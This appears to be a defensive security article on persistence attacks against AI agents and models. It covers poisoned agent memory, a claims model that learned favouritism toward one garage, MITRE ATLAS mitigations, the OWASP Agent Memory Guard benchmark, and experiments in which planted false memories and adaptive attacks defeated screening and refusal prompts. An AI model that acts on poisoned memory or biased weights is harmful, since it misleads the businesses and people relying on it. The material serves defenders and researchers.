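The administrator should replace the old model before clearing the memory. Otherwise, the old model can fill the memory with favourable notes again, and those notes could later influence the clean model. The insurer should also remove the approved Harlow Motors claims from any data it plans to use for training, because the next model could learn the same favouritism from them.

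Before changing anything, the insurer could run two tests on an isolated copy of the system. In the first, it would give a padded Harlow Motors bill to the old model with an empty memory. If the model approved the bill, that would suggest a problem in the weights, or possibly in the settings or a tool. In the second, it would give the same bill to a clean model with the old memory. Approval there would suggest that the old memory is enough to mislead a clean model. If both models approved the bill, the insurer would have to clean both sources of the problem.

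### Which label helps with which job

A tactic label is most useful during clean-up. Recording MemoryTrap as Persistence gives an investigator a reason to look for anything else that could restore the attacker's text. Deleting only the poisoned memory files would leave the changed hook and shell setting in place.

Stage labels help a manager decide who should do the work. The people who choose and download models should handle the Harlow Motors model, while the bookkeeper's assistant should go to the people who run it and can control what it saves.

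A risk entry such as OWASP's ASI06 is more useful as a checklist item before an attack. The entry's co-lead, writing for OWASP, asks how many agents let stored context shape their behaviour without enough "validation, separation, or visibility". A developer can ask of each store whether anything checks new entries, whether one user's entries can reach another user, and whether people can see what the agent has saved.

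### Which mitigations ATLAS links to persistence

ATLAS also links defences directly to techniques. The table shows the links from the July 2026 release for the nine persistence techniques, excluding links that apply only to sub-techniques.

| Technique | Linked mitigations |
|---|---|
| Manipulate AI Model | Access controls, model validation, code signing, AI Red Team |
| Training Data Poisoning | Access controls, limits on publishing data, data sanitisation, model validation, AI Bill of Materials, dataset provenance, AI Red Team |
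| LLM Prompt Self-Replication | Guardrails, guidelines, model alignment |
| RAG Poisoning | Guardrails, AI Red Team |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning | Memory Hardening, AI Red Team |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | AI Red Team |
| Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | None |
| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | Guardrails |
| AI Agent Tool Poisoning | None |

An AI Bill of Materials lists everything that went into building a system. Guardrails filter what enters and leaves a model, and guidelines are instructions for how it should behave.

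The two oldest techniques have the most mitigations, and the newer ones for agents have few. The only mitigation linked to the technique Modify AI Agent Configuration is AI Red Team, which MITRE created only on 21 July 2026. Red-teaming finds weaknesses but doesn't undo an attacker's change. MITRE's note on that link has more practical advice. It recommends access controls, approval of changes, integrity monitoring and restoration from trusted configurations.

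A defence may still exist where the entry is "None". MITRE lists malware scanning by tool registries as a mitigation for the publication of poisoned tools, and red-teaming as a mitigation for their arrival through the supply chain. These measures could keep a bad tool out, but they don't help someone who has already installed it. Some of the gaps also look like oversights. For example, MITRE's description of Memory Hardening covers stored chat history, but MITRE doesn't list Memory Hardening as a mitigation for Thread, the sub-technique for poisoned chats.

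Memory Hardening is the closest of these mitigations to a clean-up plan. MITRE recommends recording the source of every update, keeping known-good versions, and quarantining or rolling back suspicious entries. It warns that content filters don't replace these controls.

### Agent Memory Guard

The tools MITRE names under Memory Hardening include Agent Memory Guard, OWASP's reference implementation of a defence for ASI06. Its OWASP project page dates version 0.2.1 to the first quarter of 2026. The tool sits between an agent and its memory and checks every read and write. Detectors look for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets, changes to protected entries and unusual sizes. A policy file determines whether to allow, redact, quarantine or block the text. The tool also takes snapshots, which let an operator restore an earlier version of the memory.

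Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports that the tool caught 37 of 40 attacks in the project's own benchmark and raised no false alarms on 15 harmless samples. Two of the misses were access tokens slightly longer than the detector was designed to match, and the third was a large entry just under the size limit.

These are good results on a small test. With only 15 harmless samples, a tool that wrongly flags 18 per cent of ordinary text would still raise no false alarms about one time in twenty. The attacks also came from a fixed set, and the project has not yet tested against attackers who adapt to its published rules.

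More importantly, none of the benchmark's four attack categories covers a plain false statement. The bookkeeper's note contains no command, no secret and no unusual amount of text, so it would probably get through. The company could better protect suppliers' account numbers by storing them as entries that nobody may change. The tool keeps a cryptographic fingerprint of such entries and flags any alteration.

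### Defences against plain false statements

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested whether a different memory system, Aegis, could stop such statements. Aegis screens each new memory in four stages. In a separate test, this screening caught 83 per cent of indirect prompt injections and flagged 1.5 per cent of harmless text that contained suspicious words.

Karunanidhi, who works on Aegis, then planted three false statements for each of 120 questions. One set claimed that a user with 20 Spotify playlists had 15. The screening accepted all 360 statements. They made up 1.2 per cent of stored memories, but the share of correct answers fell from 85 to 30 per cent. Karunanidhi argues that better screening of the text alone wouldn't solve this, because a false sentence can look exactly like a true one. This is convincing for isolated facts, though a system could still detect when a new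 memory contradicts an old one.

Aegis's second defence ranks memories by how closely they match the question and whether they came from a trusted channel, such as the user. At the original settings, trust could outweigh a similarity difference of up to 0.175. The false statements gained 0.32 by closely resembling the questions, so the defence had no measurable effect.

Giving more weight to trust raised the penalty for an untrusted source to 0.245, while a perfect match with the question was worth only 0.45. An untrusted memory would then need a similarity advantage of about 0.54 to outrank a trusted one. This change raised accuracy under attack from 32 to 70 per cent when most untrusted memories were harmless, but accuracy fell to 4 per cent when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, because the system never retrieved them.

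The bookkeeper's company would face the same trade-off, since real suppliers also announce new account numbers by email. The company may be right to ignore every emailed change to bank details until a person confirms it, but that would be a poor rule for an assistant whose main job is to remember what arrives by email.

Instructions that tell a model to refuse suspicious memory updates are also unreliable. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested instructions that an automated search had refined. On one set of cases, the original attack planted a memory in 6.2 per cent of attempts against the model Kimi-K2.6, but an attack adapted to the defence succeeded in 64.6 per cent. Against DeepSeek-v4, the rate rose from 0.4 to 21.8 per cent.

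Probes, which detect signs of an attack in a model's internal activity, did better. They scored a random malicious document higher than a random harmless one more than 95 per cent of the time. But they require access to the model's internals, which most customers of a commercial service don't have.

Screening entries as they arrive can also fail when an attacker divides a message into parts that each look harmless alone. In an example from Gao and colleagues, one entry mentions two deployment environments, another describes the new one as faster, and a third gives its address, which belongs to the attacker. The checks they tested were much better at stopping a single harmful entry than at stopping divided or dormant ones. A defender should therefore keep snapshots and records of sources even if the screening seems to work.

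### Whether people choose the same labels

Labels help a defender only if different people apply them the same way. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

There seem to be no published kappa figures for ATLAS techniques or NIST's categories. For OWASP's 2025 LLM list, *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.76, usually considered substantial agreement, between two team members who independently labelled 100 security advisories. The team had written a detailed guide first, so people without one would probably agree less often. The team could also give an advisory several labels, and did so for 37 per cent of them.

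Language models are much less consistent. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, used three models to sort 6,639 incidents and checked a sample by hand. When the models labelled an incident as prompt injection or supply chain, they were right 93 per cent of the time. For vector and embedding weaknesses they were right 13 per cent of the time, often because the incident belonged under data and model poisoning. That mistake could send a defender to the wrong carrier, a search index that an administrator can edit, when the incident may require a new model. On a separate set of 46 incidents involving agents, the models reproduced 26 per cent of the existing labels.

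Agreement figures for other schemes give a rough comparison. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposed its own categories for AI security incidents. Its human coders reached an average agreement of 0.71, but ChatGPT's agreement with them was about 0.55. For ATT&CK, *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026) reports a mean kappa of 0.68 across 114 techniques, measured after its annotators reconsidered the sentences they disagreed on most.

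*CTI2TTP* (2026), another study of ATT&CK labels, reports a kappa of 0.76. Its annotators disagreed over whether to assign a technique when a sentence mentioned the effect of a persistence mechanism but not the mechanism itself. Reports on AI incidents could easily cause the same disagreement. For example, "The assistant kept recommending the same company" describes a lasting effect, but the cause could be a memory entry, an indexed document or the model's weights.
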